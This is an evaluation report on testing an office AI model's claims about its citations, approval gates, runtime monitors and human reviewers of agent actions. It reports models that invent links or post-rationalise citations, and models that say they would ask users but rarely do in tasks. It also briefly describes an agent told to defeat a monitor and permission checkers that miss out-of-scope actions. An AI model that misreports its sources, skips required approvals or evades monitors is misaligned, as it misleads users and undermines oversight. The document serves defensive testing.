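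A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision only if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that a system would not lose marks for combining sources. In the example, the rent review letter therefore counts, but the citation for the notice period does not, even though the lease supports half of that statement. A tester who gave half a mark for that citation would report a precision of 75%.

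To judge whether a source supports a statement, a grader adds "According to the cited pages" to the front of the statement and asks whether a reader would agree. The grader needs the page as it was when the system answered. If the assistant cites a lease on Monday and somebody replaces the file on Tuesday, a grader who opens it on Wednesday may mark a good citation as bad. The tester should save a copy of each source at the time of the answer, with its version and date, so that another grader can check the result later.

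### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

Liu and colleagues tested four search engines that wrote answers with links: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They sent each one 1,450 queries in early 2023, and human graders judged the responses. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that the graders rated as more helpful tended to have less precise citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that some systems copied text from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

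By 2026, most links worked. Onweller and colleagues gave 130 research questions to 14 models, each running as a research agent, which searches the web over many steps and writes a report. A program extracted the citations, and model graders judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts attributed to it. These are four of the eleven commercial models:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
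|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who checked only that a few links worked and looked relevant would have thought GPT-5.4 very reliable, but its sources supported less than half of what it attributed to them. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The study also left out systems that cite an organisation's internal documents, so the office assistant could do much better or worse.

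When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links stayed valid and on topic. They attribute this to information overload. Another possible reason is that longer searches produce more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The figures for the 2-call limit are probably less certain than the others, since a report based on two tool calls has little to cite.

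Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked only at links but at far more of them. Across ten models and agents, between 5% and 18% of links did not open. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and counted it as stale if the archive had a copy, which showed that the page had once existed, and as invented if it had none. Between 3% and 13% of all links were counted as invented. They call these figures lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

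Distinguishing stale links from invented ones helps a developer choose a remedy. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent were stale, which suggests that the agent had found real pages through an out-of-date index. Four other OpenAI models had no stale links, so every dead link they gave was apparently invented.

Rao and colleagues also report that research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that made a single search. That difference depends almost entirely on Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the research agents' links and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a smaller share than the average single-search model.

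Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 10% to 20% of cases, the program could not determine whether the link worked, usually because the site blocked automated visitors. Such a program tests only whether the page opens, which was already what models did best in Onweller and colleagues' results.

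### News answers

For the EBU and BBC study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in mid-2025. Among other things, they checked whether the sources supported the claims in each answer. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers, including answers that gave no source. The share was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

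A larger and more recent study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), reports more favourable results for the accuracy of chatbots' answers. It put 2,100 questions about the day's BBC stories to six chatbots, in six languages, over two weeks in February 2026. Four of the chatbots chose the right answer from five options more than 90% of the time. When they had to write their own answers, the best systems did 11% to 13% worse. These scores do not measure whether the cited pages supported the answers, so they do not show that the sourcing problems of 2025 have gone away.

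The two subjects are related, however, because more than 70% of the errors came from retrieving the wrong source or failing to find a relevant one. When a chatbot found the right article, it nearly always extracted the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, against 89% to 91% for the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources often reported different details. Links to such pages would open and look relevant even if the answer was wrong.

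### Where errors enter a research agent

Many research agents divide the work among several models. A searcher summarises pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. A statement can lose its source or change its meaning at each step. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace errors in three open-source systems by comparing what each part writes with what it received. They sort the errors into four types:

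- The part writes something that its input does not support.
- It relies on input that had no citation.
- It uses cited input but gives no citation itself.
- It gives some of the citations that the statement needs but not all.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. So most of the statements affected by the orchestrator's errors had a basis in the material, but the reader could not find it from the report.

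AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 71% of the sentences tested, more than twice the orchestrator's rate. Many of these mistakes may never have reached the report, because the orchestrator does not use everything it receives. The parts that handled a single document had much lower error rates. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 3.8% of the passages it copied from individual pages, but in 62% of the sentences that summarised all the results of a search.

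Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it passages from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. These changes raised citation recall by five percentage points and precision by three to seven. The exact shares of each error type are uncertain because the model grader's labels matched human labels for only 76% of 50 test sentences. The office assistant's supplier could run a similar check by logging which files the search returned, which passages reached the model and what the model wrote.

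### Why published rates differ

The studies behind Liu and colleagues' 74.5% from 2023 and GPT-5.4's 47.7% from 2026 differ in too many ways to show that citations became worse. Most published rates can't be compared with each other for the same reason.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on whether the unit is a single citation or a whole answer. The journalists in the EBU and BBC study rated whole answers. If each citation has a 90% chance of supporting its statement, and an answer has four independent citations, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

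Studies also differ in how they treat uncertain cases. Onweller and colleagues fail a citation if the page contradicts the facts, omits them or leaves the grader unsure. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), which tests research agents on company reports for investors, gives a separate rate for claims that nobody could verify. Suppose the cited sources support 60 of 100 statements, do not contain 25, and are behind a paywall for the other 15. The support rate is 60% if the tester counts the paywalled ones as failures and 71% if the tester leaves them out. The same choice affects link tests. Onweller and colleagues count a page that blocks their program as a broken link, while Rao and colleagues exclude most such pages because nearly all open in an ordinary browser.

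Results also depend on the questions and the systems tested. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' journalism where possible, which probably made sourcing harder than letting them choose any source. A model grader adds its own errors, which the tester should correct for as with any other failure rate.

### Whether the system used the source

A cited document can fully support a statement even if the system did not use it to produce that statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and helped to cause it. Support is clearer as a separate claim, so citation faithfulness here means only that the system used the cited source to produce the statement.

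Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalisation" for attaching a source to an answer that the model has already formed. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin", which it probably learned in training. If it then searches the documents it was given and cites one that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful.

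Some products are designed to write the answer first and then search for pages that agree with it, so their citations cannot show where the answer came from. Other products retrieve documents first, then write the answer and citations together from them. Those citations may be faithful, but they are not guaranteed to be.

The list of links is also an incomplete record of what a system read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands appear in AI search, warns against treating the list as complete, because systems visit pages that they do not cite. A log of opened files can refute a claim of faithfulness if the cited file is missing from it, but finding the file there does not show that the assistant used it.

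A better test is to remove the source and see whether the answer changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) expresses the effect as a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(statement | document present) − P(statement | document removed)

Suppose the office assistant gives the lease's end date as 31 March 2029 in 19 of 20 runs with the lease available and in 1 of 20 without it. The effect is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the answer depends on the lease. If it instead gives that date in 18 of 20 runs without the lease, the effect is only 0.05. The assistant may never have used the lease, or it may normally use the lease but find the same date in an email when the lease is missing.

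Altering the source is often more informative. The tester changes the date in a copy of the lease to 2031, leaves every other file alone and asks again. If the assistant now answers 2031, it must have used the lease. If it still answers 2029 and cites the lease, the date came from somewhere else and the citation is now wrong.

### The planting test

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, published in September 2026, use a different kind of alteration, which they adapted from Wallat and colleagues. It has three steps:

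1. A model answers a question from five passages and gives one citation for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of those sentences and add them to a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

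The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved its citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan describe this as roughly one citation in seven, but the pooled rate is 145 of 1,123, or 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight. On a fourth set, based on other web text, the rate was 2.9%.

To measure how much of this the added words caused, the researchers ran a control without them. In the main test, the control rate was zero, because removing the words restored the original input and the model, whose output was deterministic, gave its original answer. The control mattered much more in a variant where the researchers added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time with the added words, but every time without them, because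 the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited.

Wallat and colleagues, using a much larger model, had reported that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. They had no such control and counted only cases where the planted words reappeared in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan found that those words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them. The 57% and one-in-seven figures therefore measure different things.

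Khan and Bhuyan also tested three agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct answers. None of the agents cited much more faithfully, and one did slightly worse. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points but not one of two or three.

The planting test measures how easily matching words lead a model to cite a passage, which is only indirect evidence about the original citation. One in seven is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations, because a model that used the article about Ledger the first time might still be misled by the added words, and a model that answered from memory might ignore them. All four models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and worked from five short passages, so the rate may be quite different for a commercial assistant.

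### Whether a user needs faithfulness

A manager who wants to know when the lease ends can open the cited file and read the clause. If the file is current and gives the date, the manager has verified the answer, however the assistant arrived at it. This check requires only that the source is reliable and supports the answer. People, too, may remember a rule first and then look up where it is written.

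But this argument holds only if the user opens the source. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The others presumably take the link as a sign that the system looked the answer up, so an unfaithful citation misleads them.

Even a user who opens every link can miss a conflict between sources. An assistant that forms an answer and then looks for a file to support it may pass over a later amendment that contradicts it. The user sees a clause that supports the answer and has no reason to search further. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring whether research agents reveal conflicts between sources and how much effort it takes to check a claim. Both measures seem useful for the office assistant. A link to the exact clause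 saves the manager from searching a 60-page lease, and a note that two files give different dates is more helpful than an accurate citation to one of them.

Faithfulness matters most to the organisation that maintains the files. Suppose it changes the limit in its expenses policy, but the assistant keeps giving the old limit from a saved conversation while linking to the new policy. A supplier that promises answers "based on your current files" is making a claim about faithfulness, and a test of support on last month's files would not show whether that claim is true.

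### Citation claims for the office assistant

The supplier could replace "it backs its answers with sources" with six claims. They cover release 4.2 and the factual questions about the organisation's files that staff ask in an ordinary month. They don't cover attacks on the system or questions of opinion. They expire after twelve months, or sooner if the model, the search tool or the way the assistant attaches links changes. Claims tested on a sample use a 95% confidence level, and the thresholds are examples.

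| Claim | Failure event | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source opens | A link does not open for the person who asked, at the time of the answer | Zero | Inspection of the code that tests each link before display |
| It is the file described | The title or version shown differs from the file's own record | Zero | Inspection of the code that copies these details from the record |
| It supports the statement | A citation does not count under the partial-support rule | Precision of at least 90% | Sample of citations |
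| Every statement that needs support has it | A factual statement lacks full support | Recall of at least 90% | Sample of statements |
| The source is reliable | The cited file is a draft or an outdated version | At most 1% of citations | Sample, compared with the organisation's list of current files |
| The assistant used it | The answer stays the same after a tester changes the cited fact | At most 10% of altered facts | Altered copies of files |

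The claims about opening and identifying a file need no sampling because ordinary code can enforce them. The code should run with the access rights of the person who asked, since a link that works for the head of finance may not work for a trainee.

For precision and recall, statements from the same answer are not independent, so the tester could draw 300 answers and grade one random statement and one random citation from each. At most 21 failures among the statements would rule out a 10% failure rate for statements, and the same limit applies separately to citations. This sampling gives a short answer the same weight as a long one, so the claim should say that it applies to the average answer. The tester should also check that the answers still cover the question, because an assistant could reach 90% recall by leaving out whatever it could not cite.

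For faithfulness, 100 altered facts with at most four failures would be enough. The tester should mostly choose facts that appear in a single file, since otherwise the assistant may reasonably rely on an unaltered copy. Such facts leave out cases like the lease with a draft and a signed version, so some questions should involve two files that give different dates. The assistant fails such a question if it gives the date from one file and links to the other.

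## Claims that protected actions wait for human approval

The supplier also says that "nothing important happens without a human". The head of finance has two complaints about this, but only the one about the email accepting a lower price concerns an action that didn't wait for approval. The forty payments did wait, and whether the colleague who approved them read them is a question about the colleague's behaviour rather than the system's.

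A protected action is one that may run only after an authorised person has approved it. An approval gate is the mechanism that holds the action until then.

### Asking the model to wait

The supplier could add "Ask before making a payment" to the model's standing instructions, and the model would usually comply. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested three models on cases where a written policy determined whether the model should act. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of case equal weight, was between 97.3% and 100%. This kind of result supports a claim about how often a model complies. If the assistant failed to ask before 1% of payments and the office made 500 payments a year, about five would go out unapproved.

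Models are less reliable when the instruction leaves room for judgement. Pochampally asked ten models whether they would check with the user in various situations, then gave them the same situations as tasks with simulated tools. All ten checked less often in the tasks than they had said they would. One model said it would check in 47.5% of situations but did so in only 4.2%. An assistant's answer to "would you ask first?" is therefore poor evidence of what it will do, so a tester should let it act on a test account.

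*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in a prompt "Pretty Please" requests, and recommends enforcing a rule outside the model wherever the rule is concrete enough. For payments, this means that a gate written in ordinary code holds the only credentials for the payment service, so the model can request a payment but only the gate can make one. If that is true whatever the model produces, the supplier can claim as an invariant that no payment runs without approval.

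### The invariant

In words, the claim is that before every protected action, an authorised person has approved the same action with the same details, and that this approval is still valid and unused. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, makes the claim exact enough for a program to check. For every action *a*, details *d* and approval number *k*, there must be some person *p* such that

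□ [run(*a*, *d*, *k*) → ◆₂₄ₕ (approve(*p*, *a*, *d*, *k*) ∧ authorised(*p*, *a*)) ∧ ¬◆ withdrawn(*k*) ∧ ¬◆ used(*k*)]

Here □ means "at every step", ◆ means "at some earlier step", the arrow means "only if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The first ◆ applies only to the last 24 hours, which is an example limit. An approval counts as used once an action has run under it.

This invented log shows the rule at work on a payment whose amount changes:

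| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The assistant asks to pay a builder £1,200 | The gate holds the request |
| 09:10 | The head of finance approves it, as approval 17 | Approval 17 covers £1,200 to the builder |
| 09:40 | The builder corrects the invoice to £1,450 | Nothing runs |
| 09:45 | The assistant submits £1,450 under approval 17 | Blocked, because the amount differs |
| 10:05 | The head of finance approves £1,450, as approval 18 | Approval 18 covers £1,450 to the builder |
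| 10:06 | The assistant submits £1,450 under approval 18 | The payment runs |
| 10:08 | The assistant submits it again under approval 18 | Blocked, because approval 18 is used |

A looser rule that accepted any earlier approval in the same run would have let the 09:45 payment through. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) first tested this rule in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, but they propose tying each approval to the exact payee and amount instead.

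An approval meant for a single use can be used twice if two copies of a request arrive together and the gate checks both before recording the approval as used. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, tested for this on a small payment gate. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one approval, and exactly one attempt succeeded. Their gate kept its records in one program's memory, so a supplier whose gate runs on several servers would have to repeat the test on that setup.

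### What the invariant depends on

A gate could apply the formula perfectly and still let the assistant accept a lower price by email, if nobody had listed that as a protected action. The invariant rests on five narrower claims:

| Claim | Observation that would refute it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The list of protected actions is complete | An action with serious consequences is not on it | Review of everything the assistant's permissions allow |
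| The gate classifies each action correctly | It treats a protected action as routine | Labelled test actions |
| Every route to the effect passes through the gate | The bank makes a payment that the gate never handled | Review of permissions, and comparison of bank records with approvals |
| The approval matches what runs | The amount paid differs from the amount approved | Proof about the policy, and the same comparison |
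| The gate blocks when it fails | A payment runs while the approval database is down | Fault tests |

To check the list of protected actions, a reviewer can go through each permission and ask what harm its use could do and whether anyone could undo it. Reasonable people will disagree about the answers. When three annotators labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios, all three chose the same response in only 79. In one pair of scenarios, the agent is told to clean up generated files, but it moves a picture to the trash in one and permanently deletes it in the other. The organisation has to decide such cases, because testing cannot determine the right list. A sensible default is to protect every action that nobody has listed as routine, so that an omission causes a delay instead of an unapproved action.

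Payments are simple to classify if a single tool makes them. Even then, someone should check the table of tools by hand. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keywords in their names and matched the human label for 47 of 54 tools. An early version of their method also treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, so it matched unrelated Slack tools.

Emails are harder because the same tool is used to send lunch invitations and to accept prices, so a checker has to judge the content of each email. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested similar checkers in three widely used coding agents, where they decide whether an action falls within what the user asked for. The checkers wrongly approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions. A supplier that uses such a checker for emails can claim only that its miss rate is below some figure.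 For example, if the checker held all of 299 randomly chosen emails that commit the organisation to a price, the test would rule out a miss rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. To claim that such emails are never sent without approval, the supplier would have to require approval for every email to a customer, which means many more approvals.

For the claim about routes, an inspector lists every account and key available to the assistant and confirms that none can make a payment without going through the gate. Fault tests then deliberately break the gate on a test account. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) used 32 such cases, including a missing or corrupted policy file and a log the gate could not write to. The payment should stay blocked in every case, even though this also stops legitimate payments until someone repairs the gate.

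### Checking actions as they run

To apply the invariant, the gate has to keep a record of past events and check each new action against it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe a monitor for AI agents that works in four steps:

1. It records the agent's tool calls in order, with their inputs, their outputs and whether they succeeded.
2. It expresses the written rule in terms of the names and values in that record.
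3. Before the next call runs, a solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) checks whether the call would break the rule.
4. If it would, VIGIL blocks the call and reports which rule it broke.

VIGIL's precedence rules allow an event only after another event that shares a value with it. For example, a rule could allow a payment only after an approval with the same reference, computed from the payee, the amount and every other detail of the payment. This rule alone would let one approval cover the same payment twice, so limiting each approval to one use requires a further check.

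On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 violations and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 other runs. A language model that read the whole record caught only 48 violations. The solver applies its rules exactly, so VIGIL's mistakes came from the record and the wording of the rules. VIGIL records only tool calls, so it missed steps that ran inside a script. VIGIL uses a language model to draft the rules from written instructions. In one case the model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, and VIGIL then flagged a harmless change to one event. A supplier could avoid such drafting mistakes by having a person write the few rules about approval.

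*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that run shell commands. Tether runs each command in a closed environment and releases its file changes and network requests only if a policy allows them. It translates what the command did into abstract actions, such as copying or uploading a file, and applies the policy to those. Tether currently allows or denies, but Sistla and colleagues suggest that it could prompt the user instead of denying an action, which would make Tether an approval gate.

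They wrote the policy in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and proved seven invariants about it. One is that the policy denies every change to a protected system file, apart from listed exemptions. The proof covers every starting state and every finite sequence of allowed abstract actions. The same method could presumably prove that no sequence contains a payment without a matching approval, if somebody added payments and approvals to the model.

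The proof begins with the abstract actions, so it assumes that Tether translated the real command correctly. It also assumes that the core of the operating system, the program that traces commands, the network proxy and Lean all work. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation separately, partly by telling an AI agent to defeat the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the researchers fixed gaps in the translation that a proof about the policy could not have revealed.

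In tests on recorded runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's automatic permission check, a language model given the same policy in its instructions, missed 37 of the same attacks. This is good evidence for enforcing a concrete rule in code. But Tether's scope excluded background processes, databases and harm that depends on the meaning of what the agent writes, so the results do not support claims about those.

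### Rules that no gate can enforce

A gate must decide whether to allow each action before it runs, using only what has happened so far. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves which rules such a gate can enforce without blocking any sequence of actions that obeys the rule. They are the rules for which every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be repaired later, provided the gate can recognise that step from the information it keeps. The approval invariant qualifies because an unapproved payment breaks it as soon as the payment runs.

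| Rule | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|
| No payment runs without an earlier approval | Yes |
| Payments to one supplier total at most £10,000 a day | Yes, with a running total and a trusted clock |
| The assistant sends nothing after the user withdraws access | Yes |
| Every payment is later confirmed | No |
| No email commits the organisation to a price without approval | Only at some error rate, if a model judges the content |

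Suppose every payment must eventually be confirmed by its recipient. If the gate allows a payment, it cannot reverse it when no confirmation comes, and if it blocks the payment, it may have stopped one that the recipient would have confirmed. A log with no confirmation doesn't prove a violation either, because the confirmation could still arrive later. VIGIL checks such rules when the run ends, which is too late to block anything.

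The supplier can instead offer a related rule that a gate can enforce. The gate could hold the money until the recipient confirms the details, which turns the confirmation into an approval. Or it could refuse new payments to any recipient who has left an earlier one unconfirmed for a week. Neither rule guarantees that every payment is later confirmed.

Ray also tested a gate that relied on a small language model to judge the agent's calls. In 949 simulated tasks, the gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78% of the calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A better model would presumably do less damage, but it would still make some mistakes.

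Ray also shows that for some sufficiently rich rule languages, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything, which is a reason to keep the policy simple. Spending caps and withdrawal of access belong to a more limited class of rules that a program can always analyse.

### Approvals that go out of date

In the log, the builder corrected the invoice at 09:40. If the assistant had then submitted the original £1,200 under approval 17, every detail would have matched, and the gate would have paid the wrong amount unless someone had withdrawn the approval. The 24-hour limit would not have stopped the payment, because the approval was only half an hour old.

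*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from insurance. An agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it no longer justifies the payment.

The design separates the approval, which records a decision, from the permission to run the action. The controller stores the facts, rules and authority the decision depended on. If any of these changes, the controller cancels the permission, which stays cancelled even if a fact later changes back. The controller checks again immediately before the action runs, and no new event may enter the record between that check and the action.

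Bhadane and colleagues, some of whom work for a vendor of such controls, replayed 42 cases they had written themselves. The controller identified all 15 approvals that had gone out of date. It stopped 14 of the actions, but the fifteenth had already started when the facts changed, so someone had to compensate for it afterwards. The comparison system caught none, but it never rechecked approvals, so this result does not show that the design beats a simpler gate that reapplies its rules before each action. With the extra checks, 14 of 43 requests went to people instead of 5.

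The supplier has to decide which changes should cancel an approval. In a separate stress test, cancelling after any change to a case caused five needless cancellations, while cancelling only after relevant changes caused none. But if the list of relevant facts is incomplete, an outdated approval stays in force. For a payment, the list might include the invoice, the recipient's bank details, the approver's authority and the spending limit. The change also has to reach the gate's records. If the corrected invoice is sitting unread in an inbox, the gate will still pay £1,200.

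### Comparing approvals with effects

The gate's log doesn't record payments that bypass the gate. An auditor should therefore start from the bank's list of payments and look for a separate approval for each one. Suppose the bank made 412 payments for the assistant in March, and the auditor finds a matching approval for 409 of them. One payment has no approval, which refutes the invariant. For the other two, the log records an approval but not the amount.

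Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, would classify those two as undecidable, not compliant. They prove that if a required field is missing from every relevant record, nobody can decide from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events the log contains. The approval records therefore need the approver, the action and all its details, the time, and any withdrawal or use of the approval. They also need protection against later changes. Nian and colleagues rank four kinds of log from weakest to strongest: one that anyone can edit, one that only accepts new entries, one whose entries are linked so that a change to one breaks the links after it, and one with digital signatures that an outsider can verify.

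Matching each payment to its own approval also catches duplicates. Bhadane and colleagues point out that if the target system's acknowledgement is lost, a valid retry can repeat an action that already took effect. The bank might then record two payments when the gate recorded only one approval.

If every payment in March matches, the auditor has strong evidence that no payment bypassed the gate that month. But the bank's records would not show an unguarded route that nobody used, so the auditor still needs to review permissions.

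Published benchmarks rarely provide evidence for approval claims. Kekatos and colleagues found no explicit approvals in 6,899 recorded runs from AgentDojo, and only eight in 1,054 records from two other collections. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. Even an excellent AgentDojo score is therefore no evidence that an assistant waits for approval.

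### Wording the claims

The supplier could replace "nothing important happens without a human" with one claim about payments and another about emails. The payment claim is that release 4.2 never makes a payment unless someone on the finance department's list approved that payee and amount in the previous 24 hours, and the approval is still valid and unused. The claim is meant to hold even if an attacker can plant text in what the assistant reads. It does not cover changes that had not reached the gate's records or anything the bank does after accepting the instruction. It expires when the gate, its policy, the tools or the permissions change, but not when the model does.

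The email claim is that at most 1% of the emails that commit the organisation to a price are sent without approval. It is made at 95% confidence and assumes no attacker. It expires after twelve months, or earlier if the supplier changes the assistant's model or the checker that classifies its emails. If the organisation would not accept one such email in a hundred, it can require approval for all email to customers and extend the payment claim to cover it.

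## Claims that human reviewers catch bad requests

The colleague approved forty payments in three minutes, an average of 4.5 seconds each. The payment claim would hold for all forty, but the gate would have held a false invoice only until the colleague clicked "approve", and then paid it.

A working gate lets a person stop a payment. Many products also depend on reviewers stopping the bad ones, which is a separate claim. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products it examined ask users to approve actions while the agent works.

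### Why an approval rate is not enough

The easiest figure to collect is the reviewers' approval rate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions. Anthropic takes this to suggest that many people click without reading. That may be right, but most of the actions are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

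Let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *r* the share of bad requests that the reviewer rejects, and *g* the share of good requests that the reviewer approves. Then

approval rate = (1 − *b*) × *g* + *b* × (1 − *r*)

If 20 of 1,000 payment requests are bad, a perfect reviewer rejects those 20 and approves the rest, for an approval rate of 98%. A reviewer who rejects a random 2% without reading any requests has the same approval rate but lets nearly all of the bad ones through. Even the colleague's approval of all forty requests proves little, because if 1% of requests are bad, a batch of forty contains no bad ones about two-thirds of the time, and approving everything is then correct.

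The buyer therefore needs *r* and *g* separately, which correspond to a grader's sensitivity and specificity. A reviewer can get a perfect *r* by rejecting everything or a perfect *g* by approving everything. If *r* is no higher than 1 − *g*, the reviewer rejects bad requests no more often than good ones, and the review adds only delay.

### Planting bad requests

Ordinary records do not show which requests were bad, so a tester has to plant some. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe two precedents from other fields in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for the staff who review AI agents inside AI companies, and found no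 published test of those reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known-bad items among the requests that any organisation's reviewers handle.

For the office assistant, the test could work like this:

1. Define a bad request. Examples are a second payment for the same invoice, an amount that differs from the invoice, and bank details that differ from the supplier's last payment. The reviewer must be able to find the fault from the prompt and the files it links to, since otherwise a rejection would be luck.
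2. Make the planted requests harmless. The gate should recognise them and pay nothing, whatever the reviewer decides.
3. Place them at random points among real requests, about as often as bad requests occur in practice.
4. Record each decision, the time it took, and how many requests the reviewer had already handled in that session.
5. Check the real requests that the reviewer rejected, because some of them will have been good. This gives the figure for *g*.

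Reviewers should not know which requests are planted. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch real bad requests, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The organisation can tell its staff that tests happen without telling them when.

The frequency in step 3 matters because people are more likely to miss things that appear rarely, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Training does not remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

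False alarms also fall when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research. People become less ready to report a target. In an approval test, rarer bad requests would therefore tend to lower *r* and raise *g*, so a supplier that reported only *g* could present inattention as an improvement. A test in which half the requests are bad would probably make reviewers look much better than they are in their actual work. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the frequency of real targets well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

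### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test of this kind. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

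The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. They rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more prompts, would produce a fall like this. The fall is not conclusive evidence of fatigue, because Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

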